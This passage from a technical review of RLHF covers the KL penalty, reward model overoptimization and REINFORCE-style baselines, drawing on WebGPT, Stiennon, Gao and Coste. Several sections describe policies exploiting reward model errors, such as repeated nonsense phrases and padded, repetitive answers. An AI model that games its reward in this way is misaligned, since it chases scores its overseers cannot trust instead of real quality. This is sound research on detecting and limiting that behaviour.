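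Suppose the supervised model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores B 0.2 points higher. With β = 1, the best policy gives B 12% of the time. With β = 0.1 it gives B 45% of the time, and with β = 0.02, more than 99.9%. The lowest β is the best of the three if B really is better, but if the 0.2 points are an error in the reward model, it turns a rare mistake into one the policy makes almost every time.

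β also works as a price. At the optimum, moving one more nat away from the supervised model would raise the average score by just β points, which the penalty would cancel.

### How much does β matter?

A rough calculation suggests that how far the policy moves depends strongly on β. If the supervised model's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best policy scores s²/β points higher on average, and its KL divergence from the supervised model is s²/(2β²). Halving β would then quadruple the divergence.

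Stiennon and colleagues compared three PPO policies directly with best-of-n, and the policies differed only in β. The last two columns below are derived from the first two.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Total penalty (points) | Effect of a 0.1-point higher score on an answer's relative probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2.7 times |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 | 4.2 times |
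| 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 | 7.4 times |

Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five, close to the factor of four predicted by the normal approximation. An earlier policy, trained with β = 0.35 and a different supervised model and reward model, had a divergence of only 1.8 nats.

A seemingly small change in β, such as from 0.10 to 0.05, would have produced a very different policy. When labellers compared policies trained with a range of β values, moderate optimisation improved the summaries and stronger optimisation eventually made them worse. The best β also depends on the task and the reward model, so a value copied from another project may be far off.

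### Ziegler's adaptive controller

Even with β fixed, the distance can vary from run to run. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described OpenAI's first RLHF experiments with language models. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and let the code adjust β during training:

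$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

The starting model in these experiments was a pretrained language model rather than one fine-tuned on demonstrations for the task. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error e_t is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. The clip limits each change to 2%, however far the policy is from its target, so β needs about 35 updates to double. This keeps one noisy measurement from changing the penalty much, but it makes the controller slow to react.

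The KL target was 10 nats for writing with positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description. For summarisation, the penalty coefficient β was fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

The controller can fail if the policy moves too far before β has increased enough. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which proposes a competing algorithm, compared PPO with and without adaptive control. Without it, PPO reached a high reward but moved very far from its starting model. With adaptive control starting from β = 0.05, the reward began to fall partway through training because the penalty had grown large enough to dominate. WebGPT used a fixed β of 0.02, so this problem can't explain its result.

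Ziegler and colleagues also measured how close PPO came to the best policy. They used an artificial task in which a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so they could estimate the best achievable reward at each KL divergence. To do this, they sampled many continuations from the starting model and reweighted them by e^(r/β). After 2 million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of this optimum. Much longer training largely closed the gap.

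PPO can miss reward that is available at a given KL distance. A badly chosen β could cause this, and so could a policy that hasn't finished learning. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it comes very close to the highest possible win rate at the same distance without any training.

### WebGPT's 12 nats

Nakano and colleagues stopped training the 175B PPO policy after 18 iterations, when its KL divergence from the supervised model was about 12 nats over a whole attempt at a question, including the browsing. Best-of-64 diverged by at most 3.2 nats but gained 0.75 points in human preference, while PPO gained 0.32.

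An ideal optimiser could have done much more with 12 nats. Under the normal approximation, the largest possible gain in score at a given divergence is

$$s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

With the standard deviation of 0.33 points used earlier to match best-of-64's result, the formula gives a gain of 1.6 points at 12 nats. If the reward model scored those answers correctly, people would prefer them to the supervised model's about 83% of the time. By the same formula, PPO's actual gain of 0.32 points needed only about half a nat.

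The normal curve may not hold so far from the average, so the 1.6 points shouldn't be taken literally. But the gap is large enough to need an explanation. Either most of PPO's movement didn't raise the reward model's score, or PPO raised the score a lot and people didn't value the result. The paper doesn't report the policy's score on that reward model, so we can't tell which happened.

The missing score also makes it hard to judge whether β = 0.02 was too high. At a KL divergence of 12 nats, the penalty came to 0.24 points. If PPO raised the reward model's score by only the 0.32 points that people's preferences imply, the penalty cancelled three quarters of the gain and could have been a serious obstacle, but it was minor if the score rose by a point or more.

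The team's training setup points towards the second possibility. They used very large batches, which made the KL divergence grow slowly at first and made training less sensitive to β until the policy was close to converging. This let them partly replace tuning β with early stopping. They could have let the policy move farther by training longer, so 12 nats was mostly their choice, not a limit set by the penalty.

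That choice may still have been poor. Human judges compared only a couple of KL limits, so the team might not have noticed if PPO's answers were best at 5 or 25 nats. The team would have had the same difficulty with any value of β.

### Replacing human judges with a gold reward model

Measuring the best distance properly takes many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true quality of each answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back 10% for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. Then they optimised a proxy with PPO or best-of-n and checked how the gold score changed.

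The proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and most of the policies had 1.2 billion. The prompts were ordinary written instructions, with no web browsing. PPO ran without a KL penalty in all but one experiment.

As the policy moved away from the supervised model, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting score to zero, the gold scores were

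$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(a_{\mathrm{bon}} - b_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_{\mathrm{RL}} - b_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

In each formula, a mainly describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the penalty weight. The formulas came from trying different curves, not from a theory. The one for PPO can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

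Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats.

Setting the slopes to zero gives the distance at which each method's gold score peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b). For PPO, it is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b times d. Best-of-n loses all its gains when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and PPO does so at about 7.4 times. PPO therefore has more room for error when a team decides where to stop.

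Larger proxy models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The PPO formula also gives a prediction about repeated rounds of training, each with a new reward model. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and if the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher than in a single round by

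$$b_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\,\log k$$

Anthropic retrained its reward model about once a week, and Gao and colleagues' result gives one reason why this would help PPO. They derived the result from their formula and didn't test it with repeated training. It also can't hold for a very large number of retraining rounds, because each round would then cover a short distance, where the formula breaks down.

### Why PPO uses more KL than best-of-n

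PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize. Best-of-n always chooses from the supervised model's own answers, so drawing ten times as many adds only about 2.3 nats of divergence. Each PPO update starts from the policy the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps would mean about a hundred times the divergence.

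Some of that movement is unrelated to reward, as when a policy settles on one of several equally good wordings. A small, targeted change can also affect behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised.

The warning applies to WebGPT, where the KL divergence was 12 nats for PPO and 3.2 for best-of-64. This difference doesn't show that PPO optimised the reward model almost four times as hard, or that it exploited more of the reward model's errors.

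The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. At low proxy scores, PPO had a somewhat lower gold score than best-of-n. At higher proxy scores, it overtook best-of-n and reached a higher peak gold score.

This is good evidence that PPO isn't inherently worse at finding good answers. With a long enough run and a well-chosen stopping point, it could beat best-of-n even though both used the same imperfect reward model. The paper also reports visually similar results in the WebGPT environment, but only in a footnote and without figures. The main experiments can't settle what happened in WebGPT, because the gold reward model and the proxies may share blind spots that human judges don't have.

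### The penalty acted like early stopping

In the one experiment that used a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues varied its weight while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the supervised model, but it didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence. For example, a policy that settled at 10 nats because of the penalty would give answers about as good as one trained without a penalty and stopped at 10 nats.

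If the same was true in WebGPT, a different β wouldn't have helped much. The team chose a stopping point anyway, so a lower β would mainly have brought the policy to that point sooner. A β high enough to keep the policy from reaching 12 nats could have done harm, but the policy did reach that level.

At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. A team that compared settings by the reward model's score at a fixed KL budget would therefore wrongly conclude that the penalty improved the answers. Nakano and colleagues tuned PPO largely by comparing settings this way.

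Gao and colleagues had some evidence that the penalty result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's default settings. They also noted that clipping already slows the policy's movement away from the supervised model, though they didn't know why clipping seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The experiment makes it less likely that β explains WebGPT's result, but one sweep with one model size isn't enough to rule it out.

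### Does the penalty belong in the reward or the loss?

A penalty can also fail because the code calculates it wrongly. Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence over all possible answers, so training code estimates it from the answers in each batch. The obvious estimate for a token is the log-ratio, log(π/π_SFT), which is right on average but noisy. A popular alternative is

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\pi} - 1 - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\pi}$$

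The alternative estimate is also right on average, usually varies less, and is never negative. For the three-token answer in the first section, the log-ratios were 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, while the alternative gives 0.07, 0.02 and 0.15.

The code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward as a fixed number, as in the PPO recipe described earlier, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. GRPO, a later method without a critic, made the second approach popular.

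The two approaches don't produce the same update. The true gradient of the KL divergence is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward produces, on average, exactly the gradient of the KL penalty, because a policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by ∇log π. Differentiating the log-ratio directly ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which answers it writes. This leaves only ∇log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise.

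Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating the alternative estimate also gives the wrong gradient. For a single choice, it gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_SFT, π). The best policy is then proportional to π_SFT/(c − r), where c is a constant, instead of π_SFT·e^(r/β). The error is worse for a sequence of tokens, because the gradient also omits how each token affects the divergence of later ones.

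Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested both estimates in both places in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using a leave-one-out baseline instead of a critic.

| Estimate | Where the code puts it | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | No | Unstable |
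| Alternative | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| Alternative | Loss | No | Stable |

Putting the log-ratio in the reward gave better results than the incorrect versions, both on mathematics and on college science questions that weren't part of the training. The alternative in the third row is a better way to measure KL divergence, but putting it in the reward made training collapse.

The size of the error depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a small divergence, differentiating the alternative estimate gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as the correct gradient. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two models started far apart, and training worked with the correct gradient but made little progress when they differentiated the alternative estimate.

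*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) also reduces the noise, but by averaging over every possible next token at each position instead of using only the token the policy sampled. The paper derives an unbiased estimate of the gradient on the same principle.

### Was the early code affected?

The early PPO projects seem to have avoided the main mistake. Ziegler et al., Stiennon et al. and Nakano et al. all put the KL penalty in the reward, which Shah et al. describe as the standard approach for RLHF with PPO.

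Tang and Munos list the 2019 project among open-source releases that differentiate a KL estimate as a loss. This description doesn't match the equation in the 2019 paper, so the citation is probably a mistake.

A smaller error remains even when the penalty is in the right place. The gradient is correct on average only if the current policy wrote the answers, but PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, so after the first step the answers come from a slightly older policy. Stiennon and colleagues went through each batch four times, while the WebGPT team went through it once, in 128 minibatches. Clipping discourages large policy changes within a batch, so this error was probably small, but none of these papers measured it.

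## Did PPO exploit errors in the reward model?

PPO could have optimised its reward well and still lost if the reward model gave high scores to answers that people didn't like. Nakano and colleagues suspected that PPO was more exposed to this problem than best-of-n, because they had trained WebGPT's reward model mainly on answers from the supervised model and from best-of-n. Whether that explains the result depends partly on the kind of errors the reward model made.

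### Random mistakes and systematic errors

WebGPT trained its final reward model on about 16,000 comparisons, and its labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Suppose every pair contains one better answer and each labeller independently picks it with probability q. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% when q is about 84%. Under these simplified assumptions, roughly one label in six was wrong.

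Random labeling mistakes do little harm when there is plenty of data. If careful judges would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and one label in six is flipped at random, A still wins about 70% of the recorded comparisons. The reward model underestimates the gap between the two answers but still ranks them correctly. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it is unaffected. PPO gets smaller differences in reward, so a given KL penalty holds it back more.

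With only 16,000 comparisons, the mistakes don't average out completely, and the reward model learns some of them. After training, it gives the same answer the same wrong score every time, so an optimiser can find that answer and keep producing it. The mistakes are also unevenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models trained on noisy comparisons tend to memorise wrong patterns.

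Other errors are systematic from the start. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve existing summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the edit made a summary longer, the 6.7B reward model scored it higher 89% of the time, the same rate at which human judges preferred it. When the edit made a summary shorter, the rate was 66% for the reward model and 76% for human judges. The smaller, 1.3B reward model also tended to score a human-written summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. It did this about two thirds of the time on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. A policy could exploit that error by ending every summary with the same question.

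Gao and colleagues give a formula for the random case. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, and measure everything from its average. The expected quality of an answer with score x̂ is then

$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as quality does, half of any gain in score is real. Under this formula, more optimisation always improves true quality, though by less than it raises the score. But in their experiments true quality eventually fell, even though the labels contained no noise. They attributed this mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

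### Moving away from the training data

Best-of-n only returns answers written by the supervised model, and WebGPT's reward model had trained on many such answers. PPO changes what the model writes. At its stopping point of about 12 nats, an attempt by the PPO policy was, on a geometric average, about 160,000 times as probable under that policy as under the supervised model. The reward model's 16,000 training comparisons contained at most 32,000 answers, so few of them may have resembled PPO's. The 160,000 figure overstates the problem somewhat, because the 12 nats include browsing and harmless changes of wording. The training data may also have included some PPO answers, because the team combined comparisons from models trained in different ways.

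WebGPT's second reward model was trained on separate comparisons and predicted human preferences poorly for policies trained with reinforcement learning, which is some evidence for the mismatch. If PPO had exploited only accidental errors from the first set of labels, the second model wouldn't have shared them and should have predicted well. Its failure suggests that both reward models were unreliable on the same kind of text. The paper gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the errors were.

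More comparisons from the same policy might not have fixed this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will fit them best on the answers it was trained on. As the policy changes, so do its answers, and different reward model weights would fit preferences better. Training may therefore fail to reach the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons from the original policy.

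*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. It trained language models to act as reward models, using answers from three sources. All of them improved on validation data from their own source, but those trained on other models' answers didn't improve the policy's performance on downstream tasks, a problem that validation accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed.

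A reward can also stay accurate as the policy moves to new answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model as a judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions with an answer key, and checked the judge on all 25,600 answers from each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. However, these were short runs on questions with definite answers, which are easier to judge than WebGPT's explanations.

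### A reward model trained on PPO's answers

Stiennon and colleagues, whose PPO models did well, had trained their final reward models on many PPO summaries. The batches in their data table add up to roughly 65,000 comparisons, about 14,700 of which included at least one PPO summary. WebGPT's reward model trained on only slightly more comparisons than that in total. In about 8,300 of the 14,700, both summaries came from the same PPO policy, at a KL divergence of either 9.4 or 19.0 nats from the supervised model. The final PPO policies were at 14 and 18 nats, so the reward models had trained on summaries from policies about equally far from the supervised model.

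An earlier reward model had much less of this data. Only about 2,600 of its 47,000 comparisons included a PPO summary, and all of those came from one policy that had moved just 1.8 nats. When the team optimised a policy too hard against this reward model, the model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences. At 250 nats, a policy summarised a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics with a sentence that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summary of a post about a colleague who watched Netflix all day began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement". The same odd phrase in summaries of unrelated posts is a sign that the policy had found a systematic error in the reward model.

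The team didn't publish the same test for the final reward model, so we don't know how much the extra PPO summaries helped. They did measure how often it gave the higher score to the summary that labellers preferred. In the table below, each comparison is between two summaries from the same 6.7B policy, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Agreement | Supervised summaries | PPO summaries |
|---|---|---|
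| Labellers with one another | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |
| 6.7B reward model with labellers | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| 1.3B reward model with labellers | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |

The 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers 7 percentage points less often on pairs of PPO summaries, probably because these pairs were harder to judge rather than because PPO had exploited the model's errors. Labellers also agreed with one another about 10 points less often on them, although that drop is uncertain, and the researchers agreed on only about 65% of such pairs. On these figures, the 6.7B model was about as good as another labeller at choosing between two PPO summaries.

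This doesn't rule out overoptimization, because the test can't detect an error that affects all PPO summaries equally. If the reward model scored every PPO summary one point too high, its ranking of those summaries would stay the same, but it would predict that people prefer a PPO summary to an equally good supervised one 73% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Such a large error is unlikely on Stiennon's task, where PPO and best-of-n summaries with equal reward were about equally good. WebGPT has no comparable result.

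### PPO can win despite the mismatch

Gao and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence against blaming the mismatch alone. They trained each proxy reward model before PPO started and didn't update it as the policy changed, yet PPO still reached a higher peak in true quality than best-of-n did. However, their conditions were more favorable than WebGPT's, because they trained most of their proxies on 90,000 noiseless comparisons, more than five times as many as WebGPT's reward model had.

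PPO's advantage also depended on stopping at the right time. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found a similar pattern with human judges. Ordinary PPO had improved the policy by step 79, but by step 158 quality had fallen severely. The proxy reward had kept rising, so a team watching only the reward would not have known to stop.

Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest answers, as Anthropic did, should reduce errors that grow as the policy changes during training. In Gao's formula, this retraining doesn't recover what the policy loses to random noise. So if WebGPT's main problem was noisy labels, newer comparisons would have helped mostly by increasing the total number of comparisons.

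### What happens when a quarter of the labels are wrong?

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added label noise to a smaller version of Gao's experiment. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and flipped 25% of the labels before training the proxies. Under the simple model above, two labellers who were each wrong 25% of the time would agree 62.5% of the time, so these labels were noisier than WebGPT's.

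They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. One method took the average. Another took the lowest score, so that an answer did well only if all five proxies rated it highly. The third subtracted a penalty from the average when the proxies disagreed:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

Here R_i is the score from proxy i, k is the number of proxies, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This λ isn't the one used in GAE.

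Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved best-of-n's final gold score over a single proxy by up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. So noisy labels hurt best-of-n too, at least when it chose from as many as 12,500 answers. Without noise, the team had found it difficult to make best-of-n overoptimize. WebGPT's best-of-64 optimized far less against its reward model, which would have limited the damage.

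With 25% label noise, PPO with a single proxy reward model needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimizing, which substantially reduced its final performance. With ensembles that took the lowest score or penalized disagreement, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

The next table shows how often answers obtained with the disagreement penalty, through either selection or training, scored higher under the gold reward model than answers obtained with a single proxy.

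| Proxy size | Wrong labels | Best-of-12,500 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | None | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| 44 million | 25% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 7 million | 25% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

Both methods lost quality by relying on one reward model, and neither consistently lost more. These results therefore don't support the idea that label noise is mainly a problem for PPO.

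The results show PPO moving towards errors in the reward models. When PPO optimised the average score of the five proxy reward models, disagreement among them rose about threefold during training without label noise and 2.5-fold with it, because PPO was moving towards answers that some proxies scored much higher than others. With a disagreement penalty and noisy labels, disagreement rose only about 20%.

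The two methods also failed in different ways. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, PPO with a single proxy gave a long answer that repeatedly said the airport was a major hub. Best-of-n gave a short answer but mentioned an irrelevant direct flight from San Francisco. The supervised model would rarely write anything as repetitive as PPO's answer, so best-of-n would rarely have had such an answer to choose from.

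An ensemble helps only with errors that its members don't share. Coste's proxies had the same training data, so an ensemble like theirs might have done little to correct for a preference for long answers shared by most of WebGPT's labellers. Validation loss wouldn't necessarily have identified a reward model less prone to overoptimization either. Among Coste's five 44-million-parameter proxies trained without label noise, the one with the highest validation loss didn't lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did.

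### How far can 16,000 comparisons take a policy?

A reward model trained on few comparisons can support only so much optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how this limit depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the allowed KL divergence, K. They found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

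Their model treats possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the comparisons are the only information about which answers are good. They prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(1+2pM)\big)}$$

The K part is the limit given by the normal approximation in the previous section. The logarithmic part comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so a policy can't do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), and setting N = 2pM gives the logarithm.

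For WebGPT, M was about 16,000. Even with p = 1, the most generous value, log(1 + 2M) is 10.4, so the data could support at most about 10 nats of useful movement. PPO moved 12 nats, which exceeds this limit, while best-of-64 moved only 3.2. The paper also proves that, if the comparisons are well chosen, some gain is achievable up to a lower limit of log(p√(2M)), which is 5.2 nats here and still above best-of-64's 3.2.

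These numbers are only illustrative. The model assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about another, whereas a real reward model generalises between similar answers. It represents generalisation across prompts only through p, and nobody knows the right value for WebGPT. The upper limit would fall to 5.8 nats with p = 0.01 and to 3.5 nats with p = 0.001. The proof also assumes that the team chose which answers to compare without any information about their quality, but many of WebGPT's comparisons included best-of-n answers, which earlier reward models had scored highest.

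Exceeding the limit by a nat or two would not explain PPO's small gain either. With the standard deviation of 0.33 points used earlier, the ceiling on the gain at 10.4 nats is about 1.5 points, nearly five times what PPO achieved. If too little data was the problem, it was because PPO exploited errors in the scores, which can leave a policy far below the ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxies, with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, though log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%. The formula still fit well when random labelling flipped 33.6% of the labels. Because the square root of log M grows so slowly, ten times as many comparisons as WebGPT had would raise its maximum gain by only about 11%.

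They optimised the proxies with best-of-n and by reweighting sampled answers to approximate the ideal KL-penalised policy. They didn't train a policy with PPO or use human labels, so their experiments don't test whether PPO reaches the limit or how badly it performs beyond that limit.

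## Are REINFORCE and leave-one-out estimators enough?

Unlike best-of-n, REINFORCE trains the policy, but it is much simpler than PPO because it omits GAE and clipping. Its variant REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) also replaces the critic with a simple average. Since 2023, several teams have reported that such methods match or beat PPO in RLHF. If they are right, the early projects could have dropped many of PPO's components without getting worse results.

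### REINFORCE with a baseline

For a prompt x, training tries to increase the policy's average reward. The gradient of that average is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π∇log π to turn an infeasible sum over every possible answer into an average that a few samples can estimate. REINFORCE samples an answer and changes the weights to make it more likely, in proportion to its reward. The KL penalty inside R also depends on the policy, but this dependence adds only a term that averages to zero.

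The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B with equal probability, and a single weight sets the log-odds of A. Raising that weight increases log π(A) at a rate of 0.5 and lowers log π(B) at the same rate. If A scores 11 and B scores 10, the gradient estimate is 5.5 when the policy samples A and −5 when it samples B. The average, 0.25, correctly favours A, but each estimate is at least 20 times the average in magnitude, and half of them have the wrong sign.

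Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards gives an estimate of 0.25 in either case, with no noise at all. The average stays the same because, for any number b,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = b\sum_y\nabla\pi(y|x) = b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y|x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The proof takes the baseline b outside the sum, which is allowed only if b doesn't depend on the sampled answer. It can depend on the prompt, the current policy or other answers. Using an answer's own reward as its baseline would make every update zero.

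RLHF needs a baseline because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, and adding a constant to every score can make plain REINFORCE much noisier. Scores also differ greatly between prompts. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports rewards from −14.25 to 7.25 in one small batch when training a 7-billion-parameter model, and the range was still about 16 points after a full pass through the prompts. An average over all prompts can't correct for these differences, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt would score above average and a strong answer to a hard prompt below it. PPO's critic can adjust to each prompt, but it is a second large network that must also be trained.

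### Using the other answers as the baseline

Adjusting to the prompt takes less computation if we sample several answers to it and compare each one with the rest. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) used this idea in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Their 2020 paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement*, credits the formula to earlier work by Mnih and Rezende (2016).

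With k answers to the same prompt and rewards r_1 to r_k, RLOO estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x)$$

The policy draws the answers independently, so the average score of the other answers doesn't depend on answer i, and using it as the baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
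|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the other three | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| RLOO advantage | 2.67 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Reward minus the mean of all four | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | 1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

RLOO makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. The second answer scored higher than the last two, but its advantage is zero because its score equals the average of the others' scores.

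A baseline from so few answers is noisy. If a prompt has k answers whose rewards have variance σ², the RLOO advantage has variance σ²k/(k − 1). Compared with the variance under a perfect baseline, that is 100% higher for k = 2, 33% higher for k = 4 and 7% higher for k = 16. WebGPT already scored 16 answers from each browsing session, so it could have used this baseline for its writing stage without generating extra text. The baseline wouldn't have helped to judge the browsing, because all 16 answers shared the same quotes.

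GRPO, which appeared in 2024, subtracts the mean of the whole group instead, including the answer's own reward. This breaks the rule about baselines, but the harm is slight. If S is the sum of the rewards and r̄ is their mean, then

$$r_i - \frac{S-r_i}{k-1} = \frac{k\,r_i - S}{k-1} = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Subtracting the group mean therefore gives RLOO's advantages multiplied by (k − 1)/k, or 3/4 in the example. A slightly higher learning rate cancels the difference.

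GRPO then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Changing the learning rate can't cancel this step because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt. Rewards of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 would produce the same final row as in the table above, while RLOO's advantages would be ten times smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps prompts with widely spread scores from dominating training, but it also magnifies small differences that may only be errors in the reward model.

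GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping. Lambert points out that RLOO's advantage estimates would work with clipping too, so the boundaries between these algorithms are not sharp.

### REINFORCE in RLHF before 2024

DeepMind's Sparrow had already used an algorithm that its developers considered equivalent to REINFORCE with a baseline. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which tested whether a language model could replace human labellers, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google similarly chose REINFORCE over PPO because it was "simpler yet still effective".

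Lee's team found that human raters preferred their RLHF model's Reddit summaries to the supervised model's 73% of the time, and its helpful dialogue 64% of the time. Both figures fell to 61% after correcting for length. The team didn't train a PPO model for comparison, so their results show only that REINFORCE was enough to produce an improvement people noticed. Their success suggests that RLHF can work without clipping or GAE's reliance on intermediate predictions. It doesn't show that the critic is unnecessary, because the team kept one and used its predictions as the baseline.

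Li and colleagues removed the critic in a method called ReMax. It samples one answer, generates a second by always taking the most probable next token, and uses the second answer's reward as the baseline for the first. That reward doesn't depend on the sampled answer, so the gradient stays unbiased. They also proved that this baseline reduces noise in a simplified case with two possible answers, at least when the better one has a probability of at most one half. Plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline, was unstable when they used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

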